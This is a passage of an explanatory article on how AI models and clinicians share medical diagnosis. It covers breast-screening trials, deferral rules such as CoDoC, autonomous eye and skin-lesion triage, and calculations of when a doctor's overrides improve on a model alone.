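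MASAI also does not show which part of the AI method produced its results. The software sorted the women, showed the radiologists a risk score and marked suspicious areas, all in the same group. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers, while removing the second reader may have led them to miss a few. Sorting alone may have helped, if radiologists looked harder at a list they knew was high-risk. Researchers would need more groups to separate these effects, one with sorting but no marks and one with marks but no sorting. A hospital that buys only the sorting cannot assume it will get MASAI's results.

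The setting was also favourable. All the readings took place at one specialist unit, using images from one make of X-ray machine. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone.

### A separate vote and a late alert

The radiologists in MASAI knew the model's score before they decided, so the trial provides little evidence about what an independent opinion from a model adds. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to testing this. Two radiologists and a model each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women, and according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the model's results. If the model's score passed a preset threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it, so the researchers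 could find out whether women flagged only by the model had cancer. In most studies of old mammograms, nobody followed up such women at the time.

Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could also compare different combinations of readers. In the meta-analysis, two radiologists found 45 cancers and recalled 293 women per 10,000. One radiologist and the model found 47 and recalled 280. Both radiologists and the model found 48.4 and recalled 310. Adding the model to two radiologists therefore raised the number of cancers found by 3.4, while adding a second radiologist to one radiologist and the model raised it by only 1.4. These counts exclude interval cancers, and some of the extra cancers may have been overdiagnosed.

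Other studies of a model as an independent second reader are less encouraging. When the meta-analysis pooled them, using a model this way found 2% fewer cancers than double reading, with a range from 8% fewer to 5% more. Recalls varied a lot between studies, depending on the threshold and the rules for arbitration. Most of these studies were simulations on past mammograms, so researchers had to guess how arbitrators would have treated the model's findings.

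In Germany's PRAIM study, the software alerted the radiologist only after she had read the mammogram, instead of counting as a separate vote. Her first opinion was therefore her own, though it was less independent for mammograms that the software had already labelled as normal. This keeps some of the benefit of independence while leaving the decision with one person. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, and that they recalled slightly fewer women with it.

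PRAIM was not randomised, however. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they could already see the software's "normal" labels in the list of cases. Some read the cases labelled "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together and did not share annotations well with colleagues' software. The group read with AI therefore contained too many women who were probably healthy. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis.

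The researchers gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall in either group, given the model's label and the pair of radiologists. In the raw data, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it, and recalled 44.5 women with AI and 38.4 without it. After the correction, the gap in detection more than doubled, and the recall rate with AI went from 16% higher to 2.5% lower. As a check, the team ran the same analysis on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the correction can't account for unrecorded reasons why an examination fell in one group or the other.

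The alerts provide separate evidence that the software found some cancers. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts in the AI group and accepted 1,077. Those led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women, which would explain most of the estimated gain of 1.0. The benefit to the women is less clear. In situ cancers made up 0.6 per 1,000 of that gain, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right, or whether interval cancers fell.

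### Seventeen arrangements in Aberdeen

A screening service can combine a separate vote, an alert and a sorting rule in many ways, but each trial can test only one or two of them. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) compared 17 arrangements on the same 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen. Only one arrangement affected patients, and the researchers simulated the others.

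In the live arrangement, two people read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the model's output. If they cleared a woman whom the model had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram again with the model's marks visible. This happened in 1,345 cases. The senior readers recalled 55 of these women and 11 had cancer, in addition to the 106 cancers that routine reading had found. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive. The third reader had cleared four of the 11 women after the first two disagreed.

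The simulations mostly concern when to drop the second human reader. The cautious rule replaces the second reader with the model only if the model and the first reader both clear the woman. The broader rule does so whenever the two agree, including when both recommend recalling her. The researchers also tried different operating points and added the senior review to some arrangements.

| Arrangement | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
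|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, then senior review of the model's extra flags (live) | 11 more | 11.3% more | 6% more |
| Cautious rule, no senior review | Same | 12.2% fewer | 37% fewer |
| Broader rule, no senior review | 1 fewer | 5.8% fewer | 44% fewer |
| Cautious rule with senior review (main arrangement) | 11 more | 0.8% fewer | 31% fewer |

A service could find more cancers with fewer readings and no increase in recalls because the second reader causes false alarms as well as finding cancers. In Aberdeen, when the first reader and the model had both cleared a woman, the second reader's objections led to recalls but no cancer diagnoses. Avoiding those recalls offset the 55 from the senior review. However, the study included only 106 routine cancers, so this result is still compatible with losing up to about 3% of cancers.

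The savings also depend on staffing. They are 31% only if one senior reader does each extra review, and fall to 25% with two readers and 19% with three, which Aberdeen sometimes used. But most of these reviews took less than 30 seconds, so a count of readings overstates the time they needed.

No arrangement was best at everything. A service with a long queue for its assessment clinic might choose the cautious rule alone, because it led to 12.2% fewer recalls. A service that wants to find more cancers and has senior readers to spare might choose the live arrangement. Three other combinations found 8.5% to 9.4% more cancers than double reading, with fewer recalls and less work, but each missed at least one cancer that the main arrangement found.

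Simulated savings are less certain than the live result. A first reader who knows that nobody else will look may become more careful or start to rely on the model, but De Vries and colleagues had to assume that neither happens. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, simulations may also underestimate how many cases go to arbitration. The model could not read about a tenth of the mammograms it received, so gains across all women would be smaller than those in the table. There are no three-year results yet to show whether the extra detections prevented interval cancers.

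### When arbitrators overrule the model

In London, Warren and colleagues tested arbitration, the outcome of which has to be assumed in simulations. Working in pairs, 22 qualified readers arbitrated past cases from 50,000 women, both with a second human reader and with the model in that reader's place. The pairs settled 8,732 cases, 8,148 of them from women without cancer.

A simulation by Kelly and colleagues, who tested the same model at five services, had given reason for optimism. The first reader paired with the model detected 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two had detected. This is consistent with the model's misses differing at least partly from the radiologists'. Most of the cancers in both groups were of the more dangerous kinds. The model also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of the cancers that doctors found at the next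 screen, three years later.

Arbitration removed nearly all of that advantage. Before arbitration, the first reader, the model or both had flagged about 473 of the 723 cancers in the London study, while one or both human readers had flagged about 403. Arbitration cut the lead from 70 cancers to 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The arbitrators did their main job well, overruling 2,307 (74%) of the model's 3,124 false alarms in the arbitrated cases. They also overruled the model in 93 cases where the woman had cancer. Screening had found 13 of these cancers at the time, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screen. So the arbitrators spared about 25 healthy women a recall for each woman with cancer they wrongly cleared.

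Some of the 93 dismissals were more reasonable than they look. Experts had marked the true position of the cancer for 84 of the women. In 36 of them, the model had flagged the woman but had not marked the cancer. An arbitrator who looked at the marked spot and saw nothing wrong there was right about the spot, and the model was right about the woman partly by luck. In another 20, the model had marked the cancer but had put false marks elsewhere too. In 24 it had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators cleared the woman anyway. (The other four women had more than one cancer, and the model had found only one of them.)

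The arbitrators also had earlier mammograms for three quarters of the 93 women, which the model does not take into account. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, and readers often dismissed the model's findings for this reason. Senior readers in Aberdeen gave the same reason for over half of the women they cleared. Different information makes two readers more independent, but it also gives each a reason to discount the other. The London model also did not show its confidence in a finding, so a borderline mark and a near-certain one could look alike.

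An independent reader could have made the most difference for the women whose cancers surfaced later. Before arbitration, the first reader or the model had flagged about a third of the interval cancers and of the cancers found at the next screen. The arbitrators dismissed about three quarters of those. In the worked example, that rate of dismissal would make an independent pair perform worse than the radiologist alone. London's results were better than that because the arbitrators kept nearly all of the cancers that were easier to see.

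We don't know how many of the dismissed cancers a recall would have caught. Some may have been too small for an ultrasound scan or a biopsy to confirm at the time, and the woman would have gone home falsely reassured. The study's design also slightly favours the human readers. A cancer counts as screen-detected because the original readers flagged it, so together they cannot have missed any screen-detected cancers.

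Replacing the second reader also moved work to the arbitrators. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the service that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every suspicion. If one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, total reading time still fell by 36% and 44%, respectively. But some services let specially trained radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate them. At those services, the model would save radiographers' time and take up more of senior radiologists' time.

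Arbitrators might get better at using the model. Only one of the 22 had worked with AI before, and their training was a ten-minute video and 100 example cases. After the study, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the model, the second-lowest of five options. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each mark, letting the model compare earlier mammograms, and telling readers afterwards which of its findings turned out to be cancer. A service could also recall women with very high scores without arbitration.

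The instructions given to readers may matter as much as the software. Aberdeen's senior readers were told to recall women even for subtle signs of possible cancer, and MASAI's radiologists were told to recall the women at highest risk unless the result was clearly a false positive. Both studies found more cancers with AI. London's arbitrators followed their normal practice, which had developed for disagreements between two people, and found hardly any more. The three studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the instructions caused the difference in results, but a service could test this cheaply by giving the same cases to arbitrators with different instructions.

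## Referral and deferral: letting the model decide which cases a doctor sees

In the arrangements described in the last section, at least one person looked at every mammogram. Under deferral, a rule determines which cases the model decides and which go to a clinician, so the model replaces the doctor for some patients but not others. Whether this is safe depends on how well the rule sorts patients and on what happens to each group afterwards.

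### When to pass a case on

The model gives each case a score. If the score falls in a range the health service has set as safe, the model's answer becomes the result. Otherwise the case goes to a clinician. Many services would use a single safe range at the bottom of the scale, where the model clears the patient. A service could add a second one at the top, where the model sends the patient straight for tests.

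The service should set these ranges so that it defers a case if the expected harm from the clinician's errors, plus the value of the clinician's time, is less than the expected harm from the model's errors. Suppose a screening service considers one missed cancer as bad as 200 needless recalls, and values the time for one reading at a fiftieth of a needless recall. The table applies the rule to three women, with harm and time both measured in needless recalls. It assumes that, in cases like theirs, the radiologist would miss 30%, 30% and 10% of cancers and recall 3%, 10% and 20% of healthy women.

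| Chance of cancer | Model's better option | Cost if the model settles it | Cost if a radiologist reads it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Clear | 0.02 | 0.06 | Model clears |
| 1 in 100 | Recall | 0.99 | 0.72 | Defer |
| 1 in 2 | Recall | 0.50 | 10.12 | Model recalls |

A radiologist is useful for the second woman but not for the other two. The first is better off without a reading, even if the radiologist's time is free, because the risk of a false alarm outweighs the tiny chance of finding a cancer. The third needs tests whatever the radiologist concludes, so a reading only adds a chance of wrongly clearing her.

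If all errors are equally serious and the expert's time is unlimited, the model should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives this as the standard rule and traces classifiers that can decline to answer back to 1957. Researchers began to model the person who receives the declined cases only in about 2018.

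The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that among patients given a 1% chance of cancer, about 1% have it. Suppose the model gives a group of women a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer, but 1 in 1,000 of them have it. The expected loss is then 0.20 for each woman cleared and 0.11 for each reading, so the service should have deferred these women, but it would not know this from the scores.

Deciding when to defer also requires an estimate of how clinicians do on the same cases. If the radiologist misses 60% of the cancers in women like the second one, a reading has an expected loss of 1.32 and the model should recall her itself. A radiologist's average accuracy is not enough for this estimate, because the cases that are hard for the model may be just as hard for the radiologist. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) made this argument using the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, where estimating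 both the model's and the doctors' errors case by case gave better results than automating everything or nothing.

### CoDoC

Google's CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learns a deferral rule from past cases. It is an add-on to a diagnostic model that someone else has built. According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), it needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease for each past case, but it does not use the images.

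CoDoC uses these records to estimate how accurate the model and the clinicians are at each score, and defers to the clinicians wherever they do better. There may be only one or two cancers near a given score, so a rule that fitted them exactly would partly reflect chance. CoDoC smooths its estimates over neighbouring scores to avoid this. It typically defers cases with scores in the middle and leaves those with very low or very high scores to the model.

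Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, tested the rule on old mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres. With CoDoC choosing which cases went to the usual two readers and arbitration, recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Sensitivity was about the same as with double reading for everyone. Google publicised a 25% cut in false positives, but the preprint's rise in specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% implies a cut of about a fifth.

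Deferral helps only if doctors are better than the AI in some range of its scores, as the tuberculosis results show. The team applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that read chest X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka, and it improved three of them. It added nothing to the two most accurate systems, because there was almost no range of scores in which the radiologists were better. The researchers then let the rule use up to ten separate bands of scores and even trained it on the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still hardly helped. A hospital could check its own records for a range in which its doctors are better before paying for a deferral system.

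All of this used historical data. The radiologists had given their opinions during routine work, without knowing that a model would later pick their cases. Later research on deferral has mostly used simulated doctors, but Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. Ordinary deferral was no more accurate than the model alone, at 92.0% for both. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system had a third option of deferring and showing the radiologist the model's findings. But the dataset was small, and the team had to merge up to ten radiologists into one average reader, so the deferral rule could not learn each one's strengths.

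*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, had more encouraging results. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early disease. A rule that divided the scans between them cut the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

### Clearing mammograms unread in Córdoba

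The AITIC trial in Spain, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested a simpler rule on 31,301 women who had screening mammograms between March 2022 and January 2024. It used Transpara, the same software as MASAI. Scores of 1 to 7 out of 10 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help (Bahl, 2026, *Breast Imaging in Focus*).

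| | Two radiologists, no AI | Software clears low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 36.4% |

In the trial, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and they found 15.2% more cancers (confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). Recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial's abstract reports that they failed the non-inferiority test. However, Bahl told radiologists that recalls had passed, as did Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

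With the software's method, radiologists would find about 10 more cancers and recall about 70 more women for every 10,000 screened. One in seven of the extra recalls found a cancer, which is about the usual rate for this programme. All the extra recalls came from the third of women whose images radiologists read with the software's help, since nobody recalled a woman whom the software had cleared. A service might therefore reduce recalls by changing how radiologists use the software's marks, while still leaving low-scoring images unread. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, where the workload still fell by 65.5%.

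AITIC was a paired trial, in which the researchers applied both methods to the same women. Two radiologists read every examination without AI, including those the software cleared. This is a good way to find out what the software misses, because if the radiologists recall a woman it cleared, the assessment clinic can determine which reading was correct.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a post by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports 11 missed cancers with the software and 54 without it. The detection rates imply a difference of only about 30 cancers, so the two counts probably cover different kinds of misses. The 11 may include only cancers in women whom the software cleared. In ten of those 11 cases, only one of the two ordinary readers had spotted the cancer.

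The paired design also prevents researchers from using later interval cancers to compare the two methods' safety, because a cancer that either method found led to treatment. A randomised trial like MASAI allows that comparison. We also don't know how radiologists would behave if the software's decision were final. Transpara's European certificate and American clearance cover it only as an aid to a radiologist, so a clinic that left low-scoring exams unread today would be using it outside its approved purpose.

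### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Primary care clinics in the United States can already use a model that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs with no doctor interpreting them. The Food and Drug Administration authorised the model, IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), in 2018. Diabetes can damage the retina without causing early symptoms, so American guidelines recommend an eye examination every year. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* reports that only 50–60% of people with diabetes on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, had one. In smaller health systems and poorer cities, the figure was 30–40%.

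If the result is negative, the software has replaced the eye doctor for that year's examination. If it is positive, the patient gets a referral and benefits only by keeping the appointment. If the software detects 90% of patients with the disease and half of those it flags keep their appointments, 45% of patients with the disease see an eye doctor. Raising sensitivity to 95% would increase that to 47.5%, while raising attendance to 60% would increase it to 54%.

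A clinic cannot assume that patients who screen positive will go to a specialist. In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening at the point of care*, a study of telemedicine screening, 36% of patients had a positive result, but only 29% of those went to the retina specialist. More than 14% of those who went had sight-threatening disease.

The ACCESS trial randomised young people with diabetes to an immediate examination by the software or an ordinary referral to an eye doctor. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports that the software flagged 25 patients, of whom 16 (64%) saw an eye doctor within six months. In the referral group, 22% did. These percentages are not quite comparable, because the flagged patients had just heard that they might have eye disease, while the referral group had only heard that they were due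 for a check. The 64% is also imprecise because it is based on 25 patients, and the true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 81%.

A retina specialist who reviewed the images put the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. About 80 patients had the AI examination, so that specificity implies that roughly 15 of the 25 flagged patients did not have the disease. Even so, the software did not add to the eye doctors' work. They saw 16 flagged patients and 18 from the other group, and none of the 18 had the disease.

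A trial in Rwanda gives a cleaner test of attendance, because it compared only patients with positive results. The software flagged 275 of 827 patients, and the researchers randomised those 275 to get their result at once or after a person had graded their images. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for this disease, 51.5% of those told at once went to their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The difference only just reached statistical significance. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a meta-analysis, also attributes better attendance to the instant result. If that is right, a human grader who answered within minutes might do as well, but few clinics could always have one available. Most cost studies ignore the effect, as *Health Economic Considerations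 for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* points out, and so may undervalue the software.

### Skin cancer referrals in the NHS

In English skin cancer care, the model works after a GP has referred the patient, rather than before the referral as in the eye clinic. The man with the darkening mole might now see a healthcare assistant, who photographs the mole with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM, a system made by Skin Analytics, then classifies it. If DERM labels the mole benign, the man can leave the urgent cancer pathway with advice to watch for changes. If not, a dermatologist reviews the photographs and decides what to do.

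Letting a model screen referrals is attractive in dermatology because only 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in the United Kingdom turn out to be cancer. These make up about 60% of the 1.2 million referrals that dermatology services receive each year. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), the guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) that reports these figures, allowed the NHS to use the AI system DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. NICE asked for regular monitoring of the system's accuracy and for a health professional to review the result for anyone with black or brown skin. It also suggested a professional's review as an extra safeguard for other patients where necessary. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

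The rule on skin colour is a kind of deferral. One of the main studies of DERM included no one with black skin, and in another, people with black skin made up 1% of participants. The company's limited data show no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but the service can't tell whether the model's mistakes would do less harm than a doctor's, because its error rate in these patients is so uncertain.

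NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a clinician checking DERM's decisions, and says they can let it work alone once they have confidence in their local arrangements. In *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues pooled the company's data and found a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 65.4%. If 10,000 people were suitably referred and 600 of them had cancer, DERM would discharge about 6,170 without a clinician's check, including 23 with cancer. Dermatologists would see the other 3,830.

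NICE quotes an estimate that a human check would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98% and find 18 more cancers. The company charges £17 per check, so checking all the discharges would cost about £105,000, or nearly £6,000 per extra cancer found. That may be good value, but checkers also send many healthy people back to the dermatologist. In a study at two hospitals, they overturned 40–50% of DERM's planned discharges. At that rate, they would refer 2,500 to 3,100 of the 6,170 people back to the dermatologist, which would undo much of the saving.

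The same study reported no cancers among 1,783 patients whom the newer version of DERM had marked for discharge, and its researchers concluded that the check could be dropped. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) questioned this conclusion in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*. DERM had left a quarter of the referrals unassessed, and the study excluded some patients who had no final diagnosis yet. They also noticed that the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% at one hospital, and from 15.5% to 9.7% at the other, when the new version came in. New software can't halve the rate of cancer among the patients GPs refer. More likely, many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result, in which case the study would have missed their cancers.

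A later study, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), did find cancers among lesions that DERM had marked for discharge. It followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital trust in north-west England. Dermatologists checked 311 that DERM had marked for discharge. They agreed with DERM on 231 and called patients in about the other 80, four of which were cancers. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which usually grow slowly and rarely spread, and the fourth was a squamous cell carcinoma, which is more dangerous. Most dermatologists would probably think it worth calling patients in to find one cancer for every 20 of these lesions.

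Earnshaw and colleagues think it is too early to remove the check. But NIHR ARC KSS, a regional research body, reports an evaluation in which dropping the check slightly improved both costs and health at every site, though the evaluation was inconclusive overall. The disagreement is partly about values, because finding a slow-growing cancer some months late does much less harm than missing a melanoma. A service could keep the check for people at higher risk of melanoma and drop it for others, but nobody seems to have tested this.

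Supporters of DERM often quote its negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who do not have the disease. Health Tech World's *AI shown to outperform human experts for skin cancer detection* (2024) gives 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists who see patients in person. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because 94% of urgent referrals are not cancer, so a service that discharged everyone unseen would score 94%. The comparison with dermatologists is fair only if both assessed patients with the same risk of cancer.

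### What happens to the specialist's queue

The simplest danger of referral by a model is that false alarms send too many patients to the specialist's clinic. With DERM, the risk depends on what it replaces. In one study, its specificity was 73%, about the same as the 72% for dermatologists judging photographs. A hospital that used DERM instead of dermatologists to sort photographs would therefore save the dermatologists' time but would not have many fewer patients in the clinic. In another study, DERM's specificity was 45%, compared with 77% for dermatologists who saw the patients in person.

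Waiting times are the best test of whether the queue has improved, and so far the results are disappointing. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 NHS trusts before and after they adopted an AI triage system for skin lesions. The share of patients waiting more than 28 days for a diagnosis fell in some trusts and rose in others, with no consistent improvement. NHS England had expected DERM to discharge around 30% of cases, and about 22% of lesions in the north-west study never reached a face-to-face appointment.

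A model can also move patients to a different queue. DERM recognises only six kinds of benign lesion and two kinds of pre-cancer, so it can remove a patient with psoriasis from the cancer pathway without diagnosing his condition. A dermatologist seeing him in person might have diagnosed and treated him at the same visit. Instead he joins the non-urgent list, where only 63% of appointments met the 18-week target in July 2024. NICE's clinical experts doubted that DERM would free much of dermatologists' time if many patients were moved to this list.

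Researchers can catch some of these problems before a model affects anyone. According to ICT&health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis*, a team in California tested Mirai, a model that picks out women for faster follow-up after a mammogram, on more than 114,000 archived mammograms to check that it would not overwhelm the clinics. Such a test shows how many people the model would refer at a given threshold, but it can't predict whether doctors will send more patients once the service is quicker.

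Missed disease is harder to detect than a long queue. If DERM wrongly clears 23 people in 10,000 and nobody follows them up, the hospital's records will show 577 cancers, all flagged, and an apparent sensitivity of 100%. In breast screening, cancer registries reveal missed cases by picking up interval cancers, and in AITIC the second set of readings could also reveal them. Neither check is routine in skin cancer referral. Of the 85,955 lesions in the company's NHS data, only 27,747 had been through a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome that could count towards its sensitivity. Checking cleared patients later would fill the gap but take up some of the time the model saved.

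Deferral also changes the mix of cases that doctors see. In AITIC, radiologists using the software would have read about 3,640 examinations for every 10,000 women. Among the women whose examinations they read, around 2% had a cancer that the radiologists found and 15% needed a recall, compared with 0.6% and 5% in ordinary double reading. Radiologists have fewer images to read, but a much larger share of them need careful thought, and trainees lose the easy cases they would have started with.

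No trial has tested whether a harder caseload makes radiologists more tired or less accurate, but Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% by late morning. If a harder caseload made that decline steeper, a deferral rule based on radiologists' performance with their old caseload would send them cases that the model should have handled. But a radiologist with a third of the images might also finish before she tires, and might search more carefully when one woman in 50 has cancer than when one in 150 does. The AITIC result is mildly reassuring, since the radiologists who read only the riskier examinations found more cancers in total, though they also had the software's help.

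Mou and colleagues propose a rule that adjusts during the day. It tracks whether the doctor's recent decisions were right and sends more cases to the model when her accuracy drops. It beat ordinary deferral in tests that included chest X-rays, but the researchers simulated the doctors and chose how their accuracy varied. The rule also depends on learning quickly whether the doctor was right. In cancer screening, finding out may take weeks if she recalls the woman, and years if she does not.

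## Whether a doctor and a model together beat the model alone

Deferral sends each case to either the model or a doctor. More usually, both work on the same case and the doctor makes the final decision, in the hope that each will catch some of the other's mistakes. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) uses the traditional name for the idea that a person and a computer together outperform either alone, the fundamental theorem of informatics. Despite the name, this is an empirical claim, and in some recent experiments doctors with a language model have scored lower than the model alone.

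### Better than the doctor, or better than both

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75% of cases correctly on her own, a model 90%, and the doctor with the model's help 82%. The company that makes the model can correctly say that it raises the doctor's accuracy by 7 points, while a critic can correctly say that the pair is 8 points less accurate than the model alone. Complementarity requires the pair to beat both the doctor alone and the model alone, so in this example the pair would have to score above 90%.

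Many studies compare the doctor and model together only with the doctor alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for a pair that outperforms the human alone, and "synergy" for a pair that outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. Human augmentation is enough to justify a model that the law or safety concerns prevent from working alone, because the choice is then between a doctor with the model and a doctor without it. But if the model could work alone, a hospital also needs to know what the doctor adds.

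### The argument for AI alone

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research colleague Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in JAMA. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

Some argue that models already match or exceed doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the main evidence. AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients, took part in 159 simulated consultations. Doctors gave it a favourable rating for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, against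 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, at 19% lower cost. In October 2026 Microsoft reported that a new tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026).

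The gaps are large, but some comparisons were unfair to the doctors. The doctors who attempted the 56 difficult cases had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In ordinary practice, a general doctor would look things up and refer many such patients to a specialist. In one trial in the essay that involved real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days when doctors adjusted it. Some of that gain may come from software being able to check on patients more often, rather than from better judgement.

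AI alone does not always outperform doctors. Emanuel and his co-authors leave out radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). A few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm problem. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options.

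The JAMA paper predicts that the gap will widen, because models are improving quickly while doctors who rely on them may lose skills. The models' improvement is hard to dispute, since much of the evidence comes from GPT-4 and o3, which already have stronger successors.

To argue against pairing a doctor with a model, Emanuel and colleagues need a further claim, that adding a doctor lowers AI's performance at tasks where AI is better than doctors. If that claim is false, a hospital could accept the rest of their argument and still get its best results from a pair. As AI improves, they write in a passage quoted by Southwick, "having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care". They compare medicine with chess, where an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005 and computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017. They conclude that AI alone will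 probably give better care at the five tasks.

### Counting good and bad overrides

Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a doctor reviews them all. She corrects 20 of its errors (40%) but also overturns 28.5 of its 950 correct answers (3%). Together they make 58.5 errors, 8.5 more than the model alone. If the doctor would have made 120 errors on her own, working with the model roughly halves her errors, but the model alone would still make fewer.

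The doctor would break even if she corrected 20 of the model's errors and overturned 20 of its 950 correct answers, or 2.1%. More generally, if the model's error rate is *e* and the doctor corrects a share *c* of its errors, she can overturn up to *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*) of its correct answers before she does net harm.

| Model's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects, at 40% | Break-even share of correct answers overturned |
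|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.04% |

The limit drops quickly as the model improves, because fewer errors are left to correct. Emanuel made this point to Southwick using the example of a model that is right 99.9% of the time, as in the table's last row. But the table assumes that the doctor's ability to catch errors stays the same, and a fair reading also depends on how often she overrules the model. She would probably do so much less often if she knew it was right 999 times in 1,000.

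A simpler test is to look only at the overrides. In the worked case the doctor overrules the model 48.5 times and is right 20 times, or 41%. If more than half of her overrides were right, she would improve the results however good the model was. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general version of this for yes-or-no questions. Assume that when the doctor and the model agree, their shared answer stands. The pair then beats both of them exactly when most decisions that side with the doctor against the model are right, and most decisions that side with the model against the doctor are right too. (With a long list of possible diagnoses the doctor has a little more leeway, because replacing one wrong answer with another costs nothing in this count.)

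This calculation treats every error as equally bad. Suppose the model decides which patients with chest pain can go home. The 20 errors the doctor corrects are missed heart attacks, and the 28.5 correct answers she spoils are healthy people she keeps in for tests. If a missed heart attack is as bad as ten needless stays, she prevents harm equal to 200 stays and causes 28.5. Her break-even rate rises from 2.1% to 21%.

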